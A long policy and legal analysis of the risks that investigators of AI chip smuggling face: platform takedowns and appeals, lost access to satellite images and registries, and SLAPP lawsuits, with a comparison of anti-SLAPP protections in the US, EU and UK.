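Rules on hacked material are harder to work around because they restrict the document itself. In October 2020 Twitter (now X) blocked links to a New York Post story based on emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, and locked the newspaper's account for about two weeks. It soon narrowed the rule to material posted by hackers or people working with them. A contract leaked by an insider is not hacked, but a moderator usually can't tell how it left the company.

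YouTube also bans videos that sell regulated goods, such as guns and drugs. Its list does not name computer chips, but software could mistake footage of a trader quoting a price for an advertisement. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for EU users, overturned 65 of the 100 removals for restricted goods and services that it examined, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The error rate across all such removals, including those never appealed, is probably much lower.

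Opponents can organise mass reporting, in which many accounts report the same person. In December 2021, days after Twitter banned posting photographs of private individuals without their consent, far-right activists used the rule to report researchers who had identified people at their rallies. Twitter admitted that it had wrongly suspended accounts after a wave of coordinated, malicious reports. TikTok (2026) disputed an article about mass-reporting services on its platform, saying the article gave no concrete evidence. TikTok added that it had restored fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed in late 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the rest were removed because of organised reports.

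### Detection, decision and appeal

Software detected the content in 99 percent of the actions YouTube took on its own initiative in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding videos removed because YouTube had closed the whole channel. The software removes some videos itself and sends others to human reviewers. Google tells its reviewers to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, and says it takes journalistic intent into account. A film about smuggling should benefit from these exceptions if a reviewer considers the whole film and not just a few suspicious seconds.

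A first breach of YouTube's rules normally brings a warning. A later breach brings a strike, which stops the channel from uploading for a week. Three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. YouTube counts copyright strikes separately, but the same limit applies. It also terminates channels for a single case of severe abuse, or if it decides that the account exists to break a rule.

YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, mostly for spam, scams and impersonation, according to Creator Handbook, a trade site for video makers. If one termination in a thousand was wrong, that would be 12,000 channels. Each owner gets one appeal, which they must make within a year. YouTube says it upholds most terminations on appeal, but it has not published the number of successful appeals. After a wave of complaints, it reported overturning "only a handful". *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned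 As Channels Get Restored*, by Search Engine Journal, reports that some channels returned only after their owners attracted attention on X or Reddit. An unknown researcher would struggle to do that.

YouTube publishes appeal figures for individual videos. Google's *Appeals* page showed 9,456,987 removals in one quarter, in data published by early 2025. Uploaders appealed 482,453 removals, and YouTube restored 72,301 videos, or 15 percent of appeals and 0.8 percent of removals.

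TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and restored 8.4 million (4.8 percent) after further review, according to IT-Online. That share is about six times YouTube's, although TikTok's figure may include videos it restored without an appeal. TikTok also removed 143.8 million fake accounts that quarter, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. It removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, according to B360's *TikTok removes 1,961,698 videos in Nepal for Community Guidelines violations* (2026).

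#### The accounts that tracked Russian troops

In the days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Twitter locked about a dozen accounts that used open sources to track Russian military movements. Some of the analysts suspected that Russia had organised mass reports against them. Twitter denied this and said its moderators had made mistakes while looking for manipulated media. It restored the accounts, most of them quickly.

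The analysts got their accounts back, but they had been unable to post when their work mattered most. Journalists among their followers wrote about the suspensions straight away. As with copyright complaints, outsiders cannot tell whether a suspension was a mistake or the result of a successful campaign.

YouTube has made comparable mistakes with technology channels. It terminated one run by a YouTuber known as Enderman and reinstated it in November 2025. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* points out that YouTube also bans channels it considers connected to a terminated one, without making clear how it decides which channels are connected. Investigators who share an editor or a login could therefore lose several channels over one mistaken termination.

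### What moderation prevents

Platforms have good reasons for these rules. An unredacted invoice may include the name and phone number of the clerk who processed it, and that clerk may be the source. Documents may also be forged. When hackers released emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, the campaign said they had mixed false documents with real ones. If a reseller forged a shipping record, a competitor could lose its contracts long before anyone checked the document.

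Platforms also leave up many posts that break their rules. Appeals Centre Europe examined more than 2,100 cases in which users had reported a post and the platform had refused to remove it. It disagreed with the platform in 63 percent of these cases, and in 75 percent of those about violence and crime. Simply telling platforms to remove less would protect some investigators but expose others to more threats.

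### Losing the data

#### Satellite images

The US government can ask satellite companies to withhold images, and it did so during the war with Iran in 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company, first delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. It said the government had made the same request to every provider. The policy covered images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*.

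Planet said it would still release some images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could order or buy images of parts of the region, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

Planet said it imposed the first delay to stop adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies. That is a serious reason, but the images could also damage the government making the request. On 28 February a missile had hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

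Investigators of AI chips could lose images in the same way. GIJN says Planet's restriction covers the whole Middle East, which would include the Gulf states, where companies are building large AI data centres. The Federation of American Scientists used a 2025 image to check the construction claim in Ajman, and a year later it might not have been able to buy a similar image from Planet. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but their 10-metre pixels are too coarse to count cooling fans.

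#### Scraping

Scraping means collecting web pages with software. An investigator might scrape thousands of resale listings to find sellers who share a phone number. Most large websites forbid scraping in their terms of use, and US courts have treated it partly as a matter of hacking law and partly as a matter of contract law.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting pages anyone can see without logging in probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year a district judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. In January 2024 another federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public pages while logged out.

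An investigator is safest collecting public pages without an account, at least in California. Logging in to see more exposes her to a contract claim and lets the website close her account. The website can also try to block her computer, whether or not scraping is legal.

#### Closed registries

Chinese customs publishes totals by product and trading partner but not the names of importers, which is one reason investigators rely on records from countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia. Chinese company records have also become harder to access from abroad. According to 2023 news reports, Wind, a large Chinese data provider, cut off some foreign clients' access to company-registry information. Since October 2022, Hong Kong, a common stop for smuggled chips, has withheld directors' home addresses and full identity numbers in newly filed documents. Without the full numbers, investigators have difficulty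 telling whether two directors with the same name are the same person.

C4ADS could still review Chinese procurement notices, so China has not closed off all its records. American records also have gaps. In *Panjiva v. US Customs and Border Protection* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the law requires customs to disclose cargo manifests for ships but not for aircraft, and chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air.

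### European remedies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users in the EU why they restricted a post or account, and to offer a free appeal that software alone cannot decide. In practice, the explanations may be of little use. GFF, a German civil liberties group, complained that YouTube gives only generic reasons, which leave users unsure what to contest.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 percent. It also reports that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law.

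The DSA also requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. This is the rule most directly aimed at abuse, but its wording covers notices about illegal content and formal complaints, so it may not apply to people who use the ordinary "report" button to allege a breach of platform rules. KPMG's comparison of the platforms' audits lists this duty among those that received the most negative opinions from auditors.

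#### Outside dispute bodies

A user who loses an appeal can go to a certified dispute body at little or no cost. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe, one of nine such bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It could examine the disputed material in only 2,907 cases, and sided with the user in 59 percent of those. In the other 7,378, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the material.

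Suspended users fared worst. More than 5,000 eligible people asked the centre to review an account suspension, but it received enough information to decide fewer than 150 cases. According to The Sun (Malaysia), YouTube said in October 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. YouTube has since begun sending it material. The centre does not accept copyright disputes, so it could not have helped Gamers Nexus even if the channel were European.

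*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports higher success rates at User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of the authors work.

| Who reviewed | What users contested | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Removed videos, one quarter | 15% |
| Platforms' own appeals in the EU | All kinds of restriction | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Suspended accounts it could examine | 35% |
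| Appeals Centre Europe | Removed posts it could examine | 52% |
| User Rights | Cases it examined in substance | 72% |

As with Content ID appeals, stronger cases tend to get further. Users also choose which dispute body to complain to, while platforms pay the bodies' costs, so a body that often rules for users may attract more business.

Winning a case before a dispute body does not guarantee that the platform will follow the decision. At User Rights, one such body, the final outcome matched the decision in nearly 90 percent of TikTok cases but only about 13 percent of Meta cases. A YouTuber who makes car videos won before a dispute body but says his channel stayed offline, according to Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle*.

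### Does a lone YouTuber count as media?

The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) gives media organisations an extra right. Since August 2025, a very large platform that intends to remove their material or reduce its visibility under its own terms must first give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. An outlet could use that time to explain why a film shows a trader selling chips, but the platform can still go ahead afterwards. The right does not apply to illegal material, so it would not delay most copyright takedowns. It also does not apply to measures that protect children or reduce the systemic risks covered by the DSA.

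An outlet has to declare itself to each platform. It must be editorially independent, and either answer to a media regulator in an EU country or follow a recognised scheme of self-regulation, such as a press council. Bergmann (2026) complained in *Lost and found*, written for the European Broadcasting Union in March, that the forms were hard to find. YouTube accepted one account at a time, and TikTok asked for a Word document by email.

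The Act covers freelancers, but it excludes videos that users upload unless making them is a professional activity, normally done for payment or some other return. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) say that a platform should judge a declaration only on the listed conditions, not on whether it likes the outlet's content.

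A freelance reporter in Berlin who sells stories about chip smuggling and has accepted a press council's code would probably qualify. Gamers Nexus would meet the professional test because it earns its living from videos, but as an American channel it would still need to answer to a European regulator or press council. An unpaid researcher who posts satellite analysis in the evenings would probably not qualify, however careful the work. An anonymous researcher would also have to give the platform a legal name, although the platform may not publish it. Either researcher could publish through an outlet that has made the declaration, but the advance notice would cover the outlet's posts, not the researcher's own account.

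## Lawsuits meant to silence, and the laws against them

Companies can sue an investigator over what she publishes even if no platform removes it. Defending a defamation suit can cost a freelancer more than half a year's income, even if she wins. Most American states have laws meant to end weak suits early, and the EU and the UK have passed narrower ones. These laws are less effective when the claimant is in another country, as chip resellers often are.

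### Weak claims and sound ones

Two American professors, Penelope Canan and George Pring, coined the term SLAPP in the 1980s for suits against people who had spoken to a government body. Lawyers now use it for weak suits meant to burden critics who speak on almost any public matter, according to *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (2025), a survey of state laws by Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg.

To win a defamation case in the United States, a company must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about it, was at least careless about the truth, and harmed its reputation. A company that counts as a public figure must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

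Suppose a reporter writes that a reseller shipped 40 A100 servers to Shenzhen, but the customs entry described empty servers built to hold those chips. If the servers were empty and she ignored a packing list the reseller sent her before publication, the reseller's defamation claim is sound, even if it also wants to silence her. If the servers contained the chips, the claim should fail.

A trade-secret claim instead requires the reseller to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, that the secrecy gave the information value, and that someone obtained or disclosed it improperly. The reseller could have a sound claim against a clerk who copied its customer list and a weak one against the reporter who received the copy. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast a phone call that a stranger recorded illegally, because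 the call concerned a public matter. But the court expressly left open whether the same rule covers trade secrets.

A plaintiff's motive is hard to prove and often mixed. In *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation*, Whittam uses an English case to illustrate how difficult it can be to tell a SLAPP from a legitimate claim, even though harassment alongside that lawsuit suggested it was a SLAPP. Most American anti-SLAPP laws test the strength of the claim and ignore the motive, because a judge can assess strength from the evidence.

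### How the cost works

Keating and colleagues estimate that defeating a meritless defamation suit costs a median of $39,000 where no anti-SLAPP law applies. American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyers, so the winner doesn't get that money back.

Suppose a reseller with a profit of $1 million sues a freelancer who earns $60,000 a year (both figures are invented). If the case costs each side $39,000, she spends 65 percent of her annual income and the reseller spends less than 4 percent of its profit. The reseller then offers to drop the suit if she deletes the article. She can delete it for free or spend $39,000 to win, so she has a strong reason to delete an accurate story.

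A law that makes the losing claimant pay the investigator's lawyers lowers her expected legal costs. Suppose an early motion to dismiss costs the same $39,000, she has a 90 percent chance of winning it, and the judge would then order the reseller to pay 85 percent of her bill.

| | Freelancer pays, on average | Reseller pays, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own lawyers | $39,000 | $39,000 |
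| Losing claimant pays 85% of the defendant's bill | $9,165 | $68,835 |

She still pays something, not counting the cost of a trial if she loses the motion. She also has to pay the $39,000 up front unless a lawyer agrees to wait for the award.

Real bills can be much larger. CoreCivic, a private prison company, sued the investment adviser Morgan Simon and her firm over her criticism of its business. A federal judge in California dismissed the claims after finding that the criticism was true. The defendants then asked for $165,572 in fees for the early motion and another $45,651 for the work of requesting those fees (*CoreCivic Inc v. Candide Group LLC et al*, N.D. Cal. 2021). On the assumptions in the table, a freelancer with a $165,572 bill would still expect to pay about $38,900, almost the same as the median bill without any anti-SLAPP law.

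### Counting the suits

The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), a network of campaign groups, keeps the best-known European count of these lawsuits. CASE (2024) identified 1,049 filed between 2010 and 2023. The next edition counted 1,303 through the end of 2024, across 43 countries, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*.

The coalition's counts of new suits are nearly flat, at 161 in 2022, 166 in 2023 and 167 in 2024, although it says the number of suits keeps rising. Chance alone would normally change such a count by about a dozen from one year to the next. The total grows every year because it is cumulative and because the coalition keeps finding older cases, which made up 87 of the 254 additions in the latest edition. The coalition also changed its method in 2024 and stopped counting cases of state censorship, according to InPublishing's *Number of SLAPPs in Europe continues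 to rise*.

Businesses brought 42.5 percent of the suits up to 2023 and politicians 35.5 percent, according to a Council of Europe paper by Roberts Lyer and Maassen. SafeJournalists' *SLAPPs increasingly threaten democracy in Europe* reports that an earlier edition put the median claim for damages at €15,150. That is less than half the American estimate of what a defence costs.

An organisation that campaigns against abusive suits decides which suits to count as abusive. The law lecturer Coe points out in *Lawsuits Against Public Participation and the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* that there are no official statistics for the UK or Europe to check the count against. He describes a polarised debate in which some critics think campaigners have overstated the problem. But the count leaves out most threats that never reach a court. If a reseller's lawyer writes to a blogger and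 the blogger deletes a post, usually neither tells anyone.

Figures for the United States are less complete. Claimants have filed thousands of SLAPPs since 1988, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but a database run by First Amendment Watch includes only cases in which a judge cites an anti-SLAPP law. It misses suits in states without such a law, such as Wisconsin, where a 2021 suit almost bankrupted a small newspaper after it reported that a businessman had used an anti-gay slur at a county meeting.

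### Suits and subpoenas in the chip and AI industries

None of the best-documented legal disputes between chip or AI companies and their critics concerns chip diversion. The closest involves Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones.

In June 2024 YMTC sued Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, and its executive vice-president, Roslyn Layton, for libel in California. Pan reported for the South China Morning Post that they published China Tech Threat, a website that called YMTC a security risk. YMTC later dropped its state-law claims and relied on the Lanham Act, a federal law against false advertising, according to Midpage's *Yangtze Memory Technologies, Inc. v. Strand Consult* (2025). Whatever the reason, the change helped YMTC because state anti-SLAPP laws generally don't apply to federal claims.

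YMTC then brought a Lanham Act case in Washington, DC, against the American chipmaker Micron and DCI, a public affairs firm. YMTC alleged that Micron had secretly funded the website to damage a competitor. One report had urged Apple not to buy YMTC's chips, and YMTC said it lost hundreds of millions of dollars when Apple suspended its plans to buy them. On 13 August 2026 the judge dismissed the case, ruling that the website's publications were political speech and not advertising. Micron's lawyers, Hueston Hennigan, said in their announcement *Micron Scores Complete Dismissal of Lanham Act Case* that the dismissal was final.

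The law professor Tushnet thinks the judge was wrong. In *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech* (2026), she argues that secret funding by a competitor would make such publications look commercial, and that almost any factual claim can now be called political. Her objection is strong if the allegation about Micron's funding is true, but no court has decided whether it is. An independent investigator with no financial interest in the chip market should be safer under either view, and publishing their funding sources would help show that they have no such interest.

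#### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company that is already in a lawsuit can burden critics without suing them, by using subpoenas to demand documents from people outside the case. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, a small non-profit that campaigns for AI safety laws, and on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a non-profit that had criticised the company.

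OpenAI was then in litigation with Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI's subpoena asked about any role Musk had played in founding Encode and for communications with him and Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. According to his account, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode was campaigning at the time for SB 53, the California AI safety law, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

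Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said the company wanted to learn whether the groups had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode had taken a side in the Musk case, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. The motive is disputed, but even an organisation with nothing to hand over has to pay a lawyer to reply.

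Anti-SLAPP laws rarely cover subpoenas, though Virginia's lets a court award legal fees to someone who gets a subpoena quashed. If a reseller and its supplier sued each other over a cancelled order, either could subpoena a chip investigator's notes, even though she had no part in the case. She would be resisting a private company, while the New York Times reporters subpoenaed in July 2026 were resisting prosecutors.

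### What the laws change

Anti-SLAPP laws use up to four mechanisms. The Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model state law that the Uniform Law Commission adopted in 2020, includes all four.

The defendant first files a special motion for early dismissal and has to show that the suit targets speech the law covers. The Uniform Act covers speech on any matter of public concern, while New Mexico's law covers only speech addressed to a government body, so it would not cover a newspaper article about smuggled chips.

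The burden then shifts to the claimant, who must produce enough evidence on every element of the claim for a jury to find in its favour. In a defamation case, the reseller would need some evidence that the story was false and that the reporter was at fault. In 2015 Washington's supreme court struck down an earlier law because it let judges decide disputed facts that belonged to a jury, and Minnesota's law was also struck down. According to Crolla's *Topic Summary* (2026), a memo to Wyoming legislators, both states have since adopted versions of the Uniform Act.

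Filing the motion also halts discovery, the stage in which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. The halt saves money and protects a reporter's sources, because a reseller with a losing case could still use discovery to learn which clerk leaked its invoices. Washington's law stops everything, while California's lets a judge allow some discovery for good reason.

Finally, if the court dismisses the claim, the claimant pays the defendant's reasonable legal fees.

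Forty states and the District of Columbia had anti-SLAPP laws in March 2026, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Anti-SLAPP Legal Guide*. Missouri became the 17th state with a version of the Uniform Act when its governor signed a bill in July. Missouri already had a weak anti-SLAPP law, so the number of states with one is still 40.

Anti-SLAPP laws vary in quality. Virginia's has no special procedure for ending a case early. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest Developments*, Texas exempted employers' trade-secret claims against their workers from its law in 2019. If a Houston freight forwarder sued a clerk for leaking its customer list, for example, the clerk could not use the state's anti-SLAPP motion.

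#### The gap in federal court

Congress has never passed an anti-SLAPP law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state ones apply in federal court. Federal courts use their own procedure even when they decide a state-law claim such as libel. Five appeals courts, whose territories include New York, Texas, Florida, Colorado and Washington, DC, have held that the special motion in state anti-SLAPP laws conflicts with federal procedure. The appeals court covering Maine and Massachusetts has allowed the motion.

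The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is in between. In *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025), eleven of its judges ruled that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately. They assumed without deciding that California's anti-SLAPP law applies in federal court. Four of them wanted to hold that it doesn't, and two wrote that it does.

The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. It declined to review the Gopher Media ruling on 15 June 2026 (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Review Dismissal Of Appeal*, 2026) and turned down another anti-SLAPP case on 5 October, according to the docket for *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Its January decision in *Berk v. Choy* may have weakened the state laws further. The court held that Delaware could not require patients suing doctors in federal court to file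 an expert's affidavit with their complaint. In *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court* (2026), the lawyers Chance and Cuff expect judges to apply the same reasoning to anti-SLAPP motions.

Defendants may still be able to recover legal fees in federal courts that don't apply a state's early-dismissal rules. The Media Law Resource Center (2025) describes a federal court that applied New York's fee provision because the regional appeals court treats fee rules as part of a defendant's substantive rights. It also describes a 2025 ruling that Pennsylvania's new law, which President Trump had tried to use as a defendant, doesn't apply in federal court.

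#### The EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) requires member states to let courts dismiss "manifestly unfounded" claims early and to make claimants justify their case. Courts must also be able to demand a deposit to cover the defendant's costs, order an abusive claimant to pay those costs, and impose penalties. People often call it Daphne's law, after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017.

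The Directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, which leaves out most of the problem. By the coalition's narrowest definition, 8.5 percent of the suits it counted up to 2024 were cross-border. The Directive also excludes criminal complaints, which made up about a fifth of the coalition's cases up to 2023. States may go further, but Malta's law leaves out purely domestic suits, according to The Malta Independent (2025).

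All EU states except Denmark, which opted out, had until 7 May 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Academics who track the other 26 reported on their progress that day (van Houtert and Pasqua, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*). Only France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden had laws in force, according to a summary of the group's findings by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software. On 15 July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states that had not reported complete laws, including Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026). Belgium wasn't among the 14, which suggests it had told the Commission its law was complete.

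#### The UK's economic crime rules

In England and Wales, the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* lets a court strike out a SLAPP before trial if the claimant fails to show that it is more likely than not to win. The rules took effect on 18 June 2025, according to Wiggin's *SLAPPS*, a law firm's note. A claim is a SLAPP under the Act only if it meets four conditions:

1. The claimant's behaviour restrains the defendant's free speech, or is meant to.
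2. The information has to do with economic crime.
3. The defendant disclosed it at least partly to serve the public interest in fighting economic crime.
4. The claimant intends to cause harassment, expense or other harm beyond what properly run litigation normally involves.

The last condition makes the UK's test depend on the claimant's motive, which defendants will find hard to prove early in a case. A defendant who proves it is better protected than in most of the United States, because a claim with a 30 percent chance of success would probably survive under the Uniform Act but fail under the UK's test. A defendant who loses a SLAPP case also normally doesn't have to pay the claimant's costs.

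Whether chip smuggling counts as economic crime depends on a list of offences attached to the Act. The list appears to include the customs offence of exporting restricted goods, but a reseller who sends Nvidia servers from Singapore to Shenzhen may have broken only American or Singaporean law. Fraud and money laundering more clearly count. A story about the reseller giving its supplier a forged end-user certificate seems to describe fraud, but a story only about a Chinese company renting the chips may not describe an economic crime.

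| | Uniform Act (US states) | EU Directive | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits covered | Any over speech on a matter of public concern | Cross-border civil suits over speech on public matters | Suits over disclosures about economic crime |
| What saves the claim | Evidence on every element | Not being manifestly unfounded | A better than even chance of winning |
| Discovery | Stops, with narrow exceptions | No general halt | No automatic halt |
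| Costs | Losing claimant pays the defendant's fees | Abusive claimant pays costs and can face penalties | Defendant normally doesn't pay the claimant's costs |

### One report, three defendants

Suppose a freelancer in Austin, a reporter in Brussels and a researcher in London jointly publish a report on a chip reseller in Singapore. They cite customs records and a leaked email as evidence that the reseller gave a supplier a false end-user certificate and sent 40 H200 servers to Shenzhen. The reseller sues each of them for defamation, first in that person's home country and then in Singapore, which has no anti-SLAPP statute.

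#### The suits at home

Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but the freelancer may not be able to use it. A foreign company can sue an American in federal court if it claims more than $75,000, and the appeals court covering Texas has ruled that the law's burden-shifting rule doesn't apply in federal court. She can still file an ordinary motion to dismiss, which tests whether the complaint would state a valid claim if its allegations were true. If it would, discovery begins and the reseller can ask who sent her the email. In Boston she could probably use the Massachusetts anti-SLAPP law in either state or federal court, although that law is narrow. In Milwaukee she would have no anti-SLAPP law to use in either court.

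The Brussels reporter has the clearest protection, because the reseller is from outside Belgium, which makes the case cross-border. If Belgium's law follows the Directive, he can ask for early dismissal and for a deposit from the reseller. But to avoid early dismissal, the reseller only has to show that its claim is not "manifestly unfounded." If the report got the number of servers wrong, the judge might consider the claim arguable and let it continue.

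The London researcher can use the certificate to show that the report concerns economic crime, but must also prove that the reseller intended to cause unusual harm. Suing three people over one report, each in two countries, would be good evidence of that intent. English defamation law also helps, because since 2013 a company has had to show that a statement has caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. A reseller could probably show this if its supplier cut it off after the report. The Council of Europe's *SLAPPs and other Legal Threats Against Academics* calls for institutions to support researchers in this position, but someone who works alone has no institution.

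#### The suits in Singapore

If the freelancer ignores the Singapore case, the court can rule against her by default. To collect from her savings in the United States, the reseller would then have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and the SPEECH Act of 2010 would probably prevent that. Congress passed the Act after a Saudi businessman won a libel case in London against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold 23 copies in England.

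Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protects speech at least as well as the First Amendment, or if an American court would also have found the defendant liable. The reseller has to prove one of these, and also that the foreign court's jurisdiction over the freelancer met American standards. Singapore's courts have refused to adopt the American rule that protects honest mistakes about public figures, so the reseller would have to show that it would have won in the United States. If the freelancer wins, the reseller normally pays her legal fees. She can also ask a court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for the reseller to act. EFF, the digital rights group, did this in 2017 after an Australian court ordered it to remove an article about a patent company.

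The SPEECH Act covers defamation and similar claims about reputation. If the reseller sued in Singapore for breach of confidence over the leaked email, the freelancer would have to rely on general US state rules, which usually let a court refuse a foreign judgment that offends public policy. The Act also can't protect money outside the United States, so a Singapore magazine that owed her a fee might have to pay it to the reseller.

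Two articles of the Directive could help the Brussels reporter. Article 16 requires EU courts to refuse to recognize a judgment from outside the Union if the case was manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own country's law. Article 17 lets him sue the reseller in Belgium for the damage and costs the Singapore case caused him, though he might never collect if the reseller has no assets in Europe. According to EAPIL, academics who track the Directive found at a November 2025 meeting that progress on these two articles was highly uneven across the member states.

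The UK's 2023 Act doesn't cover foreign judgments. A 1920 statute lets English courts enforce judgments from Singapore, but not against someone who neither lived nor did business there and never took part in the case. The London researcher can therefore stay away and lose by default, leaving the judgment unenforceable at home, or defend the case for a chance to win but risk a loss that could be enforced in London. The freelancer doesn't face this dilemma, because the SPEECH Act lets her contest a judgment in the United States even if she took part in the foreign case.

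| Defendant | Sued at home | Singapore judgment brought home |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer in Austin | State law probably no help in federal court | Probably unenforceable if it is for defamation |
| Reporter in Brussels | Early dismissal if the claim is manifestly unfounded | Unenforceable if the case was abusive or manifestly unfounded |
| Researcher in London | Strike-out if the story concerns economic crime and the motive is abusive | Unenforceable if the researcher stayed out of the case |

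A newspaper with an office in Singapore would be more exposed than any of the three, since it has staff and money there. Reuters faced a similar problem in India after reporting in 2023 that Appin, an Indian company, had hacked executives, politicians and military officials around the world. (Lawyers for the company's founder deny that he took part in such hacking.) An Indian court ordered Reuters to take the story down, and it stayed offline for about ten months until Reuters got the order overturned.

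The order that forced a global news agency to take down its article also affected publishers it didn't bind. Appin demanded that other sites remove their coverage, and several did, including Lawfare, a national security site whose article still had passages blacked out in September 2026. Techdirt, a small American site, refused with EFF's help and kept its article online. It never heard from Appin again, according to Techdirt's *Slapp stories*.

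### Whether the laws deter weak suits

There is little evidence of how many suits these laws prevent, because a suit that a company decides not to file leaves no record. Keating and colleagues grade statutes by their text, not by what happens in court. They found that 62.9 percent of Americans lived in places with a law they graded as good in 2025, up from 33.6 percent in 2018. The News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model* reports that, according to the Missouri Press Association, the state's old law led small publishers to censor themselves. That is plausible, but both groups lobby for publishers.

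Ten states adopted or improved their laws at different times between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the survey. A researcher could test whether these changes reduced defamation suits against reporters by counting suits in those states before and after, and comparing the counts with those in states such as Wisconsin that made no changes. She would need to count suits in federal court separately, because a claimant who can no longer win cheaply in state court may sue there instead. Europe's laws are too new for this test.

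Individual cases suggest that the laws help people who are already in court. CoreCivic's critics had their case dismissed before trial and could ask for their lawyers' fees, which they could not have done under the ordinary American rule. But their large bill shows that even an early motion is expensive, though it costs less than a full trial.

### The cost to people who really were defamed

Strong anti-SLAPP laws also delay claimants who have good cases. Eric Coomer, a former executive at the voting-machine company Dominion, was falsely accused of rigging the 2020 election. He sued the Trump campaign and several others in Colorado in December 2020. The defendants filed anti-SLAPP motions, which the trial judge denied in May 2022, and their appeals lasted until April 2024, when a higher court mostly agreed with the judge. In a separate federal case, a jury found that the businessman Mike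 Lindell had defamed Coomer, and in March 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to the law firm Benesch. Alex Jones, the broadcaster who called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax, also filed anti-SLAPP motions in Texas against parents of murdered children. He lost, but his appeals delayed the parents' cases.

The right to appeal immediately causes much of this delay, but it also lets an honest reporter avoid a trial when a judge wrongly denies her motion. The Gopher Media ruling removed that right in California's federal courts. As a result, reporters there should have to spend more to fight weak suits, while claimants with sound cases should win sooner.

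Halting discovery creates a more serious problem. A reseller that really was defamed may have to show that the reporter doubted her own story, and the best evidence would be in her notes and messages. Under a full halt, the reseller can't request them until it has defeated the motion, which it may be unable to do without them. If it loses, it also pays her legal fees. The burden is heaviest for small claimants, because a large news organisation can use the same motion against a family-owned parts dealer that it wrongly accused of smuggling.

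Nevada and the District of Columbia partly solve this problem by letting a judge allow discovery that a party needs to meet its burden on the motion. A reseller could then ask whether the reporter had received its packing list before she published, but not who gave her the email.

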